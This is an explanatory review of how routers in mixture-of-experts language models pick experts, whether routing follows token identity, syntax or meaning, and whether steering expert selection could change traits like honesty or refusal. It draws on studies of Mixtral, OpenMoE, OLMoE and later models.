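# Token-based routing and the control of behaviour through expert selection in mixture-of-experts language models

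## How does a mixture-of-experts model choose experts, and why might that limit control?

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each word or word fragment passes through only a few of them. At each such layer, a small component called the router picks which experts to use. This design lets developers make a model larger without a matching rise in computation per word. It may also offer a way to control the model, because anyone who has a copy can see which experts processed a word and substitute others while the model runs, without retraining it. Whether such substitutions could make a model more truthful, or more reliable in refusing dangerous requests, depends on what the router responds to and what the experts do. Influential analyses from 2024 suggested that routers respond mostly to the word itself and its grammar.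 If so, expert selection could alter the surface of a model's text but not its higher-level behaviour.

### Hidden states and expert layers

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer updates. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. In a typical layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately, and the layer adds the result to that hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

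An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per layer, and every token uses it. An MoE layer has many, called experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers with eight experts each. Each token uses two experts per layer, so the model holds 47 billion parameters but applies only 13 billion to any one token. All tokens share the same attention parameters, and changing the experts affects attention only indirectly, through the hidden states that later layers receive.

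Current models have far more experts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion per token, and selects 16 of the 896 experts in each MoE layer for each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more training after the initial phase, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its weights came out in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Researchers who experiment on routing tend to use smaller models, often Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight experts in each layer for each token.

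Choosing eight experts out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion different selections at a single layer. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts it visits from layer to layer, and the number of possible paths is too large to count in practice. There are therefore plenty of settings to choose from, but it is unclear what they do.

### The routing equations

The router is a small linear map: a matrix W with one row of numbers per expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each number in that expert's row by the matching number in the hidden state h and adds up the products. The resulting raw scores are the router logits:

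r = W h

Top-k routing then keeps the k experts with the highest logits. Each selected expert j receives a gate weight, its share in the layer's output, from a softmax, a formula that turns scores into positive shares adding up to one:

gⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σ exp(rᵢ), where the sum runs over the selected experts only

The layer's output y is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute, with fⱼ standing for expert j's feed-forward network:

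y = Σ gⱼ fⱼ(h)

As a toy example, suppose the router chooses k = 2 of four experts for a token with hidden state h = (2, 1, 1).

| Expert | Router row | Logit | Selected? | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | yes | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | no | – |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | yes | 0.38 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | no | – |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest logits. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1.5) about 4.48, their shares are 7.39/11.87 and 4.48/11.87, or roughly 0.62 and 0.38. Experts 2 and 4 do not run, although expert 2's logit is only half a point below expert 3's.

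The third number in h does not affect routing, because every router row has a zero in the third position. If h were (2, 1, 100), the logits would be the same, and experts 1 and 3 would still run with the same gate weights. But their outputs could be quite different, because the experts process all of h, including the third number.

Real routers have the same property on a larger scale. Mixtral's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and its router matrix has eight rows, so the hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing any logit. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state into a router-visible component, which determines the logits at that layer, and a router-blind component, which has no effect on them. In the toy case these are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each layer has its own router matrix, so the split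 applies to only one layer, and information that is router-blind at one layer may be visible to the next layer's router.

Models compute the weights differently, which matters when researchers compare interventions across them. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early open family of MoE models that applies the softmax to all experts first and then keeps the top two values unchanged. In the toy case, this would give weights of 0.50 and 0.30, so the experts' combined output would be smaller. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fast implementation of Kimi K3's expert layer, describes a router that uses a sigmoid function instead of a softmax to turn each logit into a score between 0 and 1. The router adds a correction to each score to select experts, then computes the gate weights from the selected experts' uncorrected scores.

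### Shared experts and load balancing

Many MoE models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. Kimi K3 has two per layer. *MASCing* (2026), a paper on steering MoE models, explains that designers intend shared experts to hold common knowledge that the other experts would otherwise duplicate. Someone trying to control a model through its router cannot switch these experts off by changing the router's logits.

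The correction in Kimi K3's scores is part of load balancing, a second feature of nearly all MoE models, which is training pressure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large MoE model, explains that without load balancing, experts that the router happens to select more often receive more tokens and stronger training signals. The router then selects them even more often, while the other experts barely train. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) reports a training run with a penalty on large logits but no balancing term. The model had 512 experts per layer and selected 26 for each token, but it ended up using the equivalent of 28, so nearly every token went to nearly the same experts. It still predicted text about as well as a comparable dense model, so good predictions alone don't prove that a router has learned useful distinctions.

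The usual remedy adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. In OpenMoE's version it is

L = E × Σ mᵢ Pᵢ

where E is the number of experts, mᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts and one selected per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, and sending every token to one expert with full confidence gives 4. Training lowers the term by taking probability away from busy experts.

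The alternative is to adjust selection directly by giving each expert a bias that rises when it receives too few tokens. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the target for each expert as a fraction k/E of the tokens, which is 16/896, or about 1.8 percent, for Kimi K3. If the toy router used sigmoid scores, experts 1, 2 and 3 would score 0.88, 0.73 and 0.82, and adding a bias of 0.1 to expert 2's score would put it ahead of expert 3.

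Balancing keeps the experts in use, but it may also send tokens to experts that suit them less well. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, describe a tension between even load and specialisation. Balancing can also create the appearance of specialisation. Kimi-VL, a model for images and text, uses selection biases for balancing. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that when researchers set these biases to zero, the number of experts that looked exclusive to images fell from 144 to 53. Most of the apparent image specialists therefore looked that way because of the balancing, which makes the number of tokens an expert receives an uncertain guide to its function.

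### Three ways to intervene

Researchers who want to change a model's output through this machinery, or around it, have three options.

- Logit steering alters the router logits and leaves the hidden state alone, so that different experts process the same input. Adding 1 to expert 2's logit in the toy case raises it to 2, and experts 1 and 2 then run with equal weight.
- Pushing the hidden state toward an expert's router row raises that expert's logit by editing h itself, which also changes what every selected expert has to work on.
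- Routing-preserving steering edits only the router-blind component, so that the same experts run, with the same gate weights, on a different input. Changing h from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 3) would be an example.

The last two are both forms of hidden-state steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, its routing or both. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, use logit steering to promote or suppress individual experts. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, use it to force tokens onto a whole expert path. They prefer logit steering to hidden-state steering because any change in the output then comes from the choice of experts and not from an altered input. One drawback, they note, is that a bias large enough to get an expert selected also tends to give it an unusually large gate weight.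 In the toy case, raising expert 4's logit by 8, from −2 to 6, would select it with a weight of 0.98 and leave expert 1 with almost nothing.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *RARE* that, in routing-preserving steering, an edit that doesn't affect one layer's router can still shift the router logits at later layers, because the layers in between transform it. Their method therefore makes a further correction at selected later layers.

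### The argument from token routing to limited control

The case for expecting little from expert selection runs through three premises, each of which is supposed to follow from the one before.

1. Routers key on token identity and syntax.
2. An expert therefore does token-level work.
3. Selecting experts therefore changes token-level output, such as word choice or format, and not traits such as honesty or refusal.

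Premise 1 comes from the 2024 analyses. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's choice of experts followed syntax more than subject matter, and Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's choice depended mostly on the token's identity in the vocabulary and little on context. Xue and colleagues call this pattern context-independent specialization, or more plainly, it is token-identity routing. Evidence bearing on this premise concerns the router's input and includes counts of which experts receive which tokens, comparisons of the same token in different contexts, and tests of what information is carried by the component visible to the router.

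The step to premise 2 relies on how experts train. An expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so one that receives mainly colons and brackets should become good at whatever the model needs to do at those tokens. But the step also assumes that an expert's work is as narrow as the grounds on which the router chose it, which the equations don't guarantee. In the toy case, the router chose expert 3 based on the first two numbers of h, but the expert's output could still depend entirely on the third. For this reason, and because of load balancing, token counts can't establish how narrow an expert's work is. Studies of what an expert adds to the hidden state, and of what the model can no longer do without it, provide better evidence.

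Premise 3 is intuitively appealing because an honest and a dishonest answer about whether a treatment worked may differ by only one word, and refusals use much the same everyday vocabulary as helpful replies. If experts handle tokens, there may be no honesty expert to promote. The premise also assumes that token-level changes stay small. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes context for the next, so a different opening word could in principle change the whole answer. Fayyaz and colleagues start from the opposite hypothesis, that some experts become entangled with particular skills, traits or tendencies.

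Logit steering is the most direct test of premise 3, provided that researchers measure a trait and not just wording, and compare the chosen experts with random ones given the same boost. Routing-preserving steering keeps the same experts running, so if it makes a model more or less honest, the trait can change without a change in selection. Changing the selection might still change the trait too. A push toward an expert's router row is harder to interpret because it changes both the selection and the input, so an experimenter has to hold one fixed to know which caused the effect.

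The premises can also fail separately. If routers turned out to respond to meaning, premise 3 would lose its support but could still be true, because experts chosen by topic might have nothing to do with honesty. If someone reliably changed a model's honesty or refusals by switching experts, premise 3 would be false even if every router only sorted tokens.

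## What did the Mixtral and OpenMoE analyses find?

The token-routing premise rests on two 2024 findings. OpenMoE's finding about token identity is a much stronger claim than Mixtral's finding about syntax. Both papers used the same basic method of running text through the model and counting which tokens reach which experts, which a 2022 paper had already tried on an older kind of model.

### Hand-picked specialists in ST-MoE

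In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) studied a model with an encoder, which reads a text with pieces cut out, and a decoder, which writes the missing pieces. Both had six expert layers, with 32 experts in each layer. They passed a batch of text through the model and looked by hand at what each expert received.

In the encoder, some experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly verbs, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. The tokens sent to one expert included "died", "falling", "identified", "closed" and "lost". At every layer, at least one expert specialised in the markers that stand for gaps in the text. But Zoph and colleagues say they picked these examples from among many experts with no clear specialty, so the examples don't show how common specialised experts are.

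They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. They measured the entropy of the routing for the gap markers, which is higher when tokens spread more evenly over the experts. It was 3.4 at every decoder layer, close to the 3.5 that a perfectly even spread over 32 experts would give. In the encoder it ranged from 1.2 to 2.2, equivalent to an even spread over about three to nine experts. They suspected the training task was the cause, because gap markers make up more of the decoder's tokens, and load balancing there works on smaller groups of tokens with a narrower range of meanings.

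A multilingual version of the model had encoder experts for numbers and for prepositions, and one expert received both "for" and the French "pour". No expert specialised in a language, which Zoph and colleagues also attribute to load balancing. Training balanced the load within groups of two to four sequences, which contained a few languages at most, so every expert had to take tokens from every language. The lack of language experts may therefore be a result of this balancing rather than a limit on what a router can distinguish.

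### Mixtral: little sign of topic, some sign of syntax

Jiang and colleagues describe their routing study as a small analysis, and it takes up about a page of the Mixtral paper. To see whether experts had specialised in fields such as mathematics, biology or philosophy, they used The Pile, a large public collection of text sorted by source. For each source, they plotted the share of tokens sent to each of the eight experts, as either first or second choice, at layers 0, 15 and 31 (the first, a middle one and the last).

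ArXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers had very similar distributions of expert assignments at every layer. Only DM Mathematics, a collection of synthetic maths text, was marginally different. The difference was clearest at the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the collection's narrow range of language, and note that hidden states are close to the input tokens at the first layer and to the output tokens at the last. Unusual vocabulary should therefore affect routing most at those two layers.

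The evidence that routing follows syntax is more limited. It comes from sample passages of Python code, mathematics and English, with each token coloured by its first-choice expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially at the first and last layers. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert even though they consist of several tokens. Jiang and colleagues concluded that expert choice seemed more aligned with syntax than with domain, but they didn't count how often tokens with the same grammatical role shared an expert.

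They did count how often consecutive tokens went to the same expert. The ranges below cover eight sources of text.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | about 46% |

The first chance level is one in eight. For the second, if a token has used two of the eight experts, the probability that two random picks for the next token miss both is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54 percent. That leaves a probability of about 46 percent for at least one match.

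At layer 0, neighbouring tokens were barely more likely than chance to share a first-choice expert, but at layer 15 they were about twice as likely as chance to do so. Jiang and colleagues were interested in this mainly because it affects how efficiently a computer can run the model, since an expert needed for the last token is worth keeping in fast memory. It is also evidence about what the router responds to, because neighbouring tokens are usually different vocabulary items that share mostly their surroundings. Runs of identical tokens, such as repeated indentation, could also produce matches, but those should appear at layer 0 too, where the rate is close to chance. The rise by layer 15 therefore suggests that context had some influence on routing in the middle of the model, although the paper doesn't test this.

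### OpenMoE: from subjects down to single tokens

Xue and colleagues ran a longer series of tests on their main model, OpenMoE-8B/32E. Four of its 24 layers, every sixth one, are expert layers. Each has 32 experts, and a token uses two of them. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers' plots show the third expert layer.

OpenMoE first compared routing across seven text sources, including ArXiv, books, GitHub and Wikipedia. Most experts did not specialise by source, though expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. Routing also differed little between four programming languages (Assembly, Blitzmax, Java and Python).

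Routing in OpenMoE did differ between human languages. In a test on TED talks in twelve languages, Simplified and Traditional Chinese tokens both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens to expert 14. Subject matter can't explain the difference, because the material was the same in each language, but vocabulary can, because different languages mostly use different tokens.

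The next test used conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with eight kinds of task. Maths stood out most, which Xue and colleagues attributed to the special symbols in maths problems. They also found that neighbouring positions in the text, such as 256 to 259, tended to use similar experts. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky and Oseledets, 2025) later reported that routers use position as well as meaning.

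The clearest pattern appeared when Xue and colleagues plotted individual tokens. Each of the seven they chose (the full stop, the comma, "1", "2", "a", "an" and "ed") went mostly to a few experts. They found this striking because the same token occurs in very different contexts. For example, "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can be a whole word or the start of "another". They concluded that the router assigns tokens by their identity, not by higher-level meaning.

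To check other tokens, they measured how unevenly each token's occurrences were spread over the 32 experts, using the standard deviation of the experts' shares. This is zero for an even spread and about 0.17 if every occurrence goes to one expert. They left out tokens with 128 occurrences or fewer, because rare tokens look uneven by chance. Most of the remaining tokens had fairly high values, and the values were higher for tokens than for positions.

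### Favourite tokens

Xue and colleagues also listed the ten tokens that each expert received most. Some of the lists group words with similar grammatical roles.

| Expert | Some of its top ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 14 | is, are, be, was, has, not |
| 21 | =, and, newline, tab, the |
| 27 | I, it, we, he, the |
| 30 | have, has, had, ed, ing |
| 31 | can, will, would, not, to |

Expert 21 had earlier looked like a mild specialist in code and maths, but Xue and colleagues point out that its list of top tokens includes "=", "and" and the newline token, which are more common in such texts. An expert can therefore look like a subject specialist when it only handles a few tokens that are common in that subject.

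The full set of lists supports this explanation for "=", which appears only under expert 21. The support is weaker for newline, which is in the top ten for 26 of the 32 experts. Either newline tokens are routed to many experts, which would be an exception to the rule that each token has a few fixed experts, or they are so common that even the small share sent outside their usual experts puts newline in the top ten elsewhere. The second is plausible because more than half of the early training data was code.

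The pattern for the token "ed" is also less clear than the main plot suggests. It appears in the top ten of experts 28, 30 and 31, but each occurrence can use only two experts. If all the lists describe the same layer, not every occurrence of "ed" went to the same pair of experts. Something other than the token's identity must then have affected the routing, but the lists don't show whether it was the word that "ed" belonged to, its position or something else.

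### Did training fix the routing early?

Xue and colleagues next asked when these preferences had formed. They plotted the routing of "ed" and "an" in versions of the model saved after 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion training tokens and after one trillion. The plots overlapped almost completely, even though the developers had changed the training after 780 billion tokens. They had cut the share of code from about 52 to 15 percent and replaced a mixture of fill-in-the-gap tasks with ordinary next-token prediction.

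OpenMoE explains this by saying that routing reinforces itself. Once a token usually goes to one expert, that expert gets better at processing it. Sending the token to an expert that has never seen it would make predictions worse, so training pushes it back to the first one. It infers that routing probably settled around the warm-up stage, the first 10,000 steps of training.

The evidence that routing settled so early is indirect, because warm-up covered roughly 20 billion tokens and the first saved version comes at roughly 200 billion. The OpenMoE paper says that storage limits prevented saving more versions and that such early settling was unexpected. The test of the new data mix is also limited, because the version at 800 billion tokens had seen only 20 billion tokens of it, and only the one-trillion version had trained on it for long. The plots do show that the routing of two very common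 tokens hardly changed between roughly 200 billion and one trillion tokens.

The claim that fine-tuning leaves routing unchanged has weaker support, because it was inferred from a different measurement, the share of tokens that experts skip. Each expert in OpenMoE can take only a limited number of tokens. Once full, it skips any further tokens routed to it, which happens more often late in a text. The model skipped few tokens on ordinary training text but many on chatbot conversations and multilingual text. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 58,000 conversations to try to reduce the skipping, and the share of skipped tokens barely changed. They took this as a sign that the routing had stayed the same. But two experts could exchange many of their tokens without changing the total number skipped, so the routing could still have changed considerably.

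Based on their findings, Xue and colleagues suggested a simpler design. Developers could remove the trainable router after warm-up and feed a layer's input directly to the experts, before attention adds context. If routing depended only on the token, a fixed table with one entry per vocabulary item could replace the router.

### Syntax and token identity are different claims

Later papers often cite these results together. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, list ST-MoE, Mixtral and OpenMoE as studies that concluded that expert choice depends mainly on the token. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a paper on what experts specialise in, cites both Mixtral and OpenMoE for the view that experts respond to token-level or syntactic features. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) separates the two findings more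 carefully, citing Mixtral for the absence of clear domain specialisation and OpenMoE for routing by token identity.

The distinction between token identity and syntax matters because syntax depends on context. The word "can" is an auxiliary verb in "she can swim" and a noun in "a can of soup". A router that responds only to token identity must send both to the same experts, while one that responds to syntax could send the verb to an expert that also handles "will" and "would", and the noun to a different one. The syntax router would already be using information that attention brought in from the surrounding words, which makes it closer to a router that responds to meaning.

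Mixtral's results don't show routing by token identity alone. Indentation tokens could always go to the same experts whether or not routing depends only on token identity. But when the separate tokens of a word such as "self" or "Question" share an expert, the router is treating different vocabulary items alike, perhaps because they belong together. The increase in shared experts between neighbouring tokens at layer 15 is also hard to explain by token identity alone.

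Xue and colleagues, who introduced the idea of context-independent specialization, also tested for it in Mixtral and in DeepSeek-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They plotted five common tokens for each model, including "is", "it", "ed" and "ing". DeepSeek-MoE showed clear token-identity routing, and Mixtral didn't. They suggest that Mixtral lacks it because its developers probably built the model by upcycling, that is, by copying the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into experts.

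Another possibility is that models route by token identity because they are poorly trained. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, believe that insufficient training explains the OpenMoE result. OpenMoE was a weak model, scoring about 26 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is barely better than guessing. But DeepSeek-MoE was trained on two trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as OpenMoE, and showed the same pattern in the five-token test. Undertraining may be part of the explanation, but it would have to account for DeepSeek-MoE's result as well.

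### What average counts can hide

Both papers rely on averages over a large body of text, which can conceal the effect of context. Suppose that a router sends "can" to experts 1 and 2 when it is a verb and to experts 3 and 4 when it is a noun, and that 98 percent of its occurrences in a corpus are verbs. Almost all occurrences of "can" would then go to two experts. By the OpenMoE measure, this would look like strong token-identity routing, although the router separates the two uses perfectly. A router that uses context can therefore also produce the concentration on a few experts that token-identity routing predicts.

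A better test would compare the experts that the same token receives in different contexts. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, point out that the OpenMoE study didn't do this. The study's example tokens were also poorly suited to showing an effect of meaning, because full stops, digits, articles and a verb ending vary much less in sense than a word like "bank".

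Averages can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose 90 percent of the tokens in biology and philosophy papers are the same everyday words and punctuation, which go to the same experts, and the other 10 percent are technical terms, which go to entirely different experts for each subject. The two distributions would then differ by only 10 percentage points in total, spread over Mixtral's eight experts. Jiang and colleagues judged similarity from bar charts and gave no numerical measure, so they could have missed such a difference. It would be easy to miss when comparing ArXiv, PubMed and PhilPapers, because all three consist largely of academic prose.

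The choice of layers is another weakness. Xue and colleagues plotted "an" and "ed" at all four expert layers, saw no special pattern at any of them, and so used a single layer elsewhere. Hayashi and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh in criticising the OpenMoE paper for reporting only one layer, but the check covered just two tokens from a vocabulary of about 256,000. Depth matters in the Mixtral figures, which cover three layers. The rate at which neighbouring tokens share a first-choice expert roughly doubles between layer 0 and layer 15, and a study of layer 0 alone would have found almost no such effect.

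Counts also don't show what causes the router's choice. Ye and colleagues object that earlier analyses mostly correlate routing with outside variables, such as subject or part of speech, without isolating what drives the selection. A hidden state carries information about a token's identity, grammar, position and meaning, and these tend to vary together. For example, the token "=" is a particular vocabulary item, has a fixed grammatical role, and mostly occurs in code and maths. An expert that receives it could be responding to any of these properties. To separate them, a researcher would have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

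Neither team changed the routing to see how the model's output would change, or measured what an expert contributes after it receives a token. Their evidence is therefore relevant only to the first premise of the argument for limited control, and the two papers support different versions of that premise.

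## Do later models still route by token?

Neither of the 2024 papers compared the experts chosen for the same token in different contexts. Later researchers have done this, and have also repeated the older counts on models with more experts and longer training. They find that token identity still strongly influences routing, especially in the first layers, but that context or meaning also matters in every model tested for it. How far a model's experts specialise depends partly on how its developers balanced the load across experts during training.

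### Subjects and words in OLMoE

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, described a small model whose training data, code and intermediate versions are all public. It has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight experts per layer for each token. They trained it from scratch on 5.1 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as OpenMoE. To compare its experts with Mixtral's, they defined two measures:

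domain specialization = tokens from a domain that use the expert / all tokens from that domain

vocabulary specialization = occurrences of a token that use the expert / all occurrences of that token

If tokens were spread evenly, each OLMoE expert would process 12.5 percent (8/64) of a domain's tokens, and each Mixtral expert would process 25 percent (2/8). Mixtral's experts stayed close to 25 percent for every domain, as Jiang and colleagues had also found. Many of OLMoE's experts were far above or below 12.5 percent for distinctive sources such as arXiv and GitHub, though not for C4, a general collection of web pages. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every arXiv token. If that expert handles a much smaller share of other text, vocabulary alone can't explain the difference, because scientific papers contain the same commas and words like "the" and "a" as other text.

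Elsewhere, vocabulary explains much of the routing. In layer 7, expert 3 scored highest for "brother" in 91 percent of cases and for "husband" in 70 percent. Expert 43 received "Iranian", "Lebanon" and "Egypt", and expert 4 received units and measurements. Muennighoff and colleagues connect these patterns to the domain results. Books mention relatives more often than scientific papers do, and expert 3 is one of the most used experts in that layer for books. Papers and code both contain many measurements, which may be why text from arXiv and GitHub often goes to the same experts there.

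These lists group words by meaning, whereas many of OpenMoE's put "is" with "was" and "can" with "will". Grouping by meaning doesn't require context, since a model can represent "brother" and "husband" similarly before attention adds any. But some of the most extreme figures may come from context, because a token needed only ten occurrences to qualify for the lists, and ten occurrences of "Armenian" could come from one or two articles.

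OLMoE also provides a better test of whether routing settles early, because Muennighoff and colleagues saved a version after 20 billion training tokens. Xue and colleagues had suspected that OpenMoE's routing settled within roughly that many tokens, but had saved no version from that period. Muennighoff and colleagues measured router saturation, the share of a token's experts that match those it uses at the end of training. The share expected by chance is 12.5 percent. Saturation was about 60 percent in the most settled layer after 20 billion tokens, and up to about 80 percent after 40 percent of training. Routing therefore takes shape early but keeps changing after the first 20 billion tokens. The first layer settled much more slowly than the rest.

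However, early settling is not evidence of routing by token identity. The measure compares the same tokens in the same texts at two points in training, so a router that depends on context could settle just as quickly.

### Part of speech in six models

Jiang and colleagues based their claim about syntax on a few coloured passages. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) measured how closely routing follows part of speech. They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and labelled every token with the part of speech of its word. For each part of speech at each layer, they found the k experts that received the most of its tokens, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token, and calculated the share of its tokens that those experts handled. The table gives averages over 13 parts of speech and all layers.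 Its last column shows how often a small neural network correctly predicted a token's part of speech from its expert path alone.

| Model | Share handled by the k busiest experts | Share under an even spread | Part of speech predicted from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
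| Qwen1.5-MoE | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

Every model concentrates each part of speech on a few experts. The effect is strongest for symbols and punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5 percent of punctuation.

But these figures could reflect token identity rather than grammar. Most punctuation consists of a handful of tokens, so a router that responded only to token identity would also send it to a few experts. The path predictions have the same problem. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without any routing information, is right 91 percent of the time, more often than predictions from any of the paths. The network could also have learned the typical paths of particular words, because Antoine and colleagues let the same word appear in both the training and the test data. A cleaner test would use words like "can",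 whose part of speech changes with context.

Xue and colleagues tested five common tokens in Mixtral, the most informative case, and found no clear routing by token identity. If that holds for other tokens, something other than token identity must explain why half of the tokens of a given part of speech go to two of Mixtral's eight experts.

### Separating a word from its meaning

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), a revision of their earlier paper, reports two controlled tests on six models. The largest was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and selects eight of 256 experts per layer. The others were DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two Mixtral models and two Llama 4 models.

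The first test uses 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". If routing depended only on the token, two uses of a word would share as many experts when their senses differ as when they match.

The second test changes one word and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. In "My last show was glorious!", the researchers replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", a near-synonym, or "notable", which is less similar in meaning. They then checked which replacement shared more experts with "glorious".

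Two random selections from a small set of experts overlap more than two from a large set, so the researchers corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts the two selections have in common, k the number selected and N the total. Two random selections in DeepSeek-R1 share 8²/256 = 0.25 experts on average. Identical selections score 1, and two uses of a word that share six of their eight experts score 5.75/7.75, or about 0.74.

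In both tests and all six models, two uses of a word shared significantly more experts when the meaning matched. The differences in overlap were small, ranging from near zero to about 0.06, which in DeepSeek-R1 is less than half an expert out of eight. Most of the overlap remained when the senses differed. In the first test, the plotted scores run from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 in the DeepSeek models and from 0.7 to 1 in the Mixtral models, whichever sense the word had.

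The first test shows that context affects routing, since the word stays the same apart from endings such as "carries". The second shows that different words with similar meanings share experts. A router could do this without any context if the model represents "glorious" and "splendid" alike from the start. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a related result: the languages a model understands well use similar experts, although their tokens differ.

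The set-up may also make meaning more prominent than it is in ordinary text. Olson and colleagues asked each model to define the target word in its context, then supplied the start of an answer ending in that word. Because the definition comes next, representing the word's sense at that point is unusually useful for predicting the text that follows.

They add an example from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on a simulated science task. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler features, they found a feature that was active on "Wait" and also on "bet", "probably" and "attempt". They interpret it as a sign of doubt and double-checking, and report that these tokens went mostly to a small set of experts. This is one case, inspected by hand, but token identity can't explain the shared routing because the words are different.

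### From the first layer to the last

Wang and colleagues compared which experts identical text activated in two different contexts, at every layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. They tested the word "apple" in everyday text and in code, and a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. The two contexts activated many of the same experts in the first layer, and the overlap shrank in later layers. These are only two examples, but *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) also found that "bank" activates few of the same experts in a sentence about a river as in one about a central bank.

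The router is a linear map, so similar hidden states get similar logits. Before the first expert layer, attention has acted only once, and the hidden state is still close to the token's embedding. Each further layer mixes in more of the context, which explains why routing changes with depth. Consistent with this, Antoine and colleagues found that in three of their six models, removing the early layers from the path hurt part-of-speech prediction more than removing the late ones.

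Meaning affects routing most clearly in the middle layers, where Olson and colleagues found the largest gap between matching and different senses. The gap was smallest in the early and late layers. Neighbouring tokens in Mixtral were also most likely to share an expert in the middle layers.

In OLMoE, vocabulary specialization increases with depth. Muennighoff and colleagues measured it separately for the token the model has just received and the one it is about to predict, and found that later layers follow the predicted token more closely. For example, "The capital of France is" and "She took the train from London to" end in different tokens, but "Paris" is a plausible next word for both, so a router that followed the prediction might send "is" and "to" to the same experts. It might also send "is" to different experts in "My favourite colour is". Such routing still works at the level of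 tokens, but it is not token-identity routing, because the prediction depends on the whole context.

This may also explain an odd result from gpt-oss-20b. In its last layers, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts when the model processed them as prompts. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that a single handwritten paragraph had used most. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10 percent on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially on text that included answers. They suspect the overlap in experts comes from the fixed wording with which gpt-oss begins its output, since a comparable collapse didn't appear in an ERNIE 4.5 model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. So if two contexts share experts in a late layer, the shared token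 may not be the reason, because unrelated tokens may use the same experts.

Token identity therefore influences routing most in the first layer and for punctuation, and it probably accounts for much of the overlap in routing between different senses of a word. It is less clear how directly the router responds to token identity, because Ye and colleagues found it mostly in the component of the hidden state that does not affect routing.

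### Balancing over small or large batches

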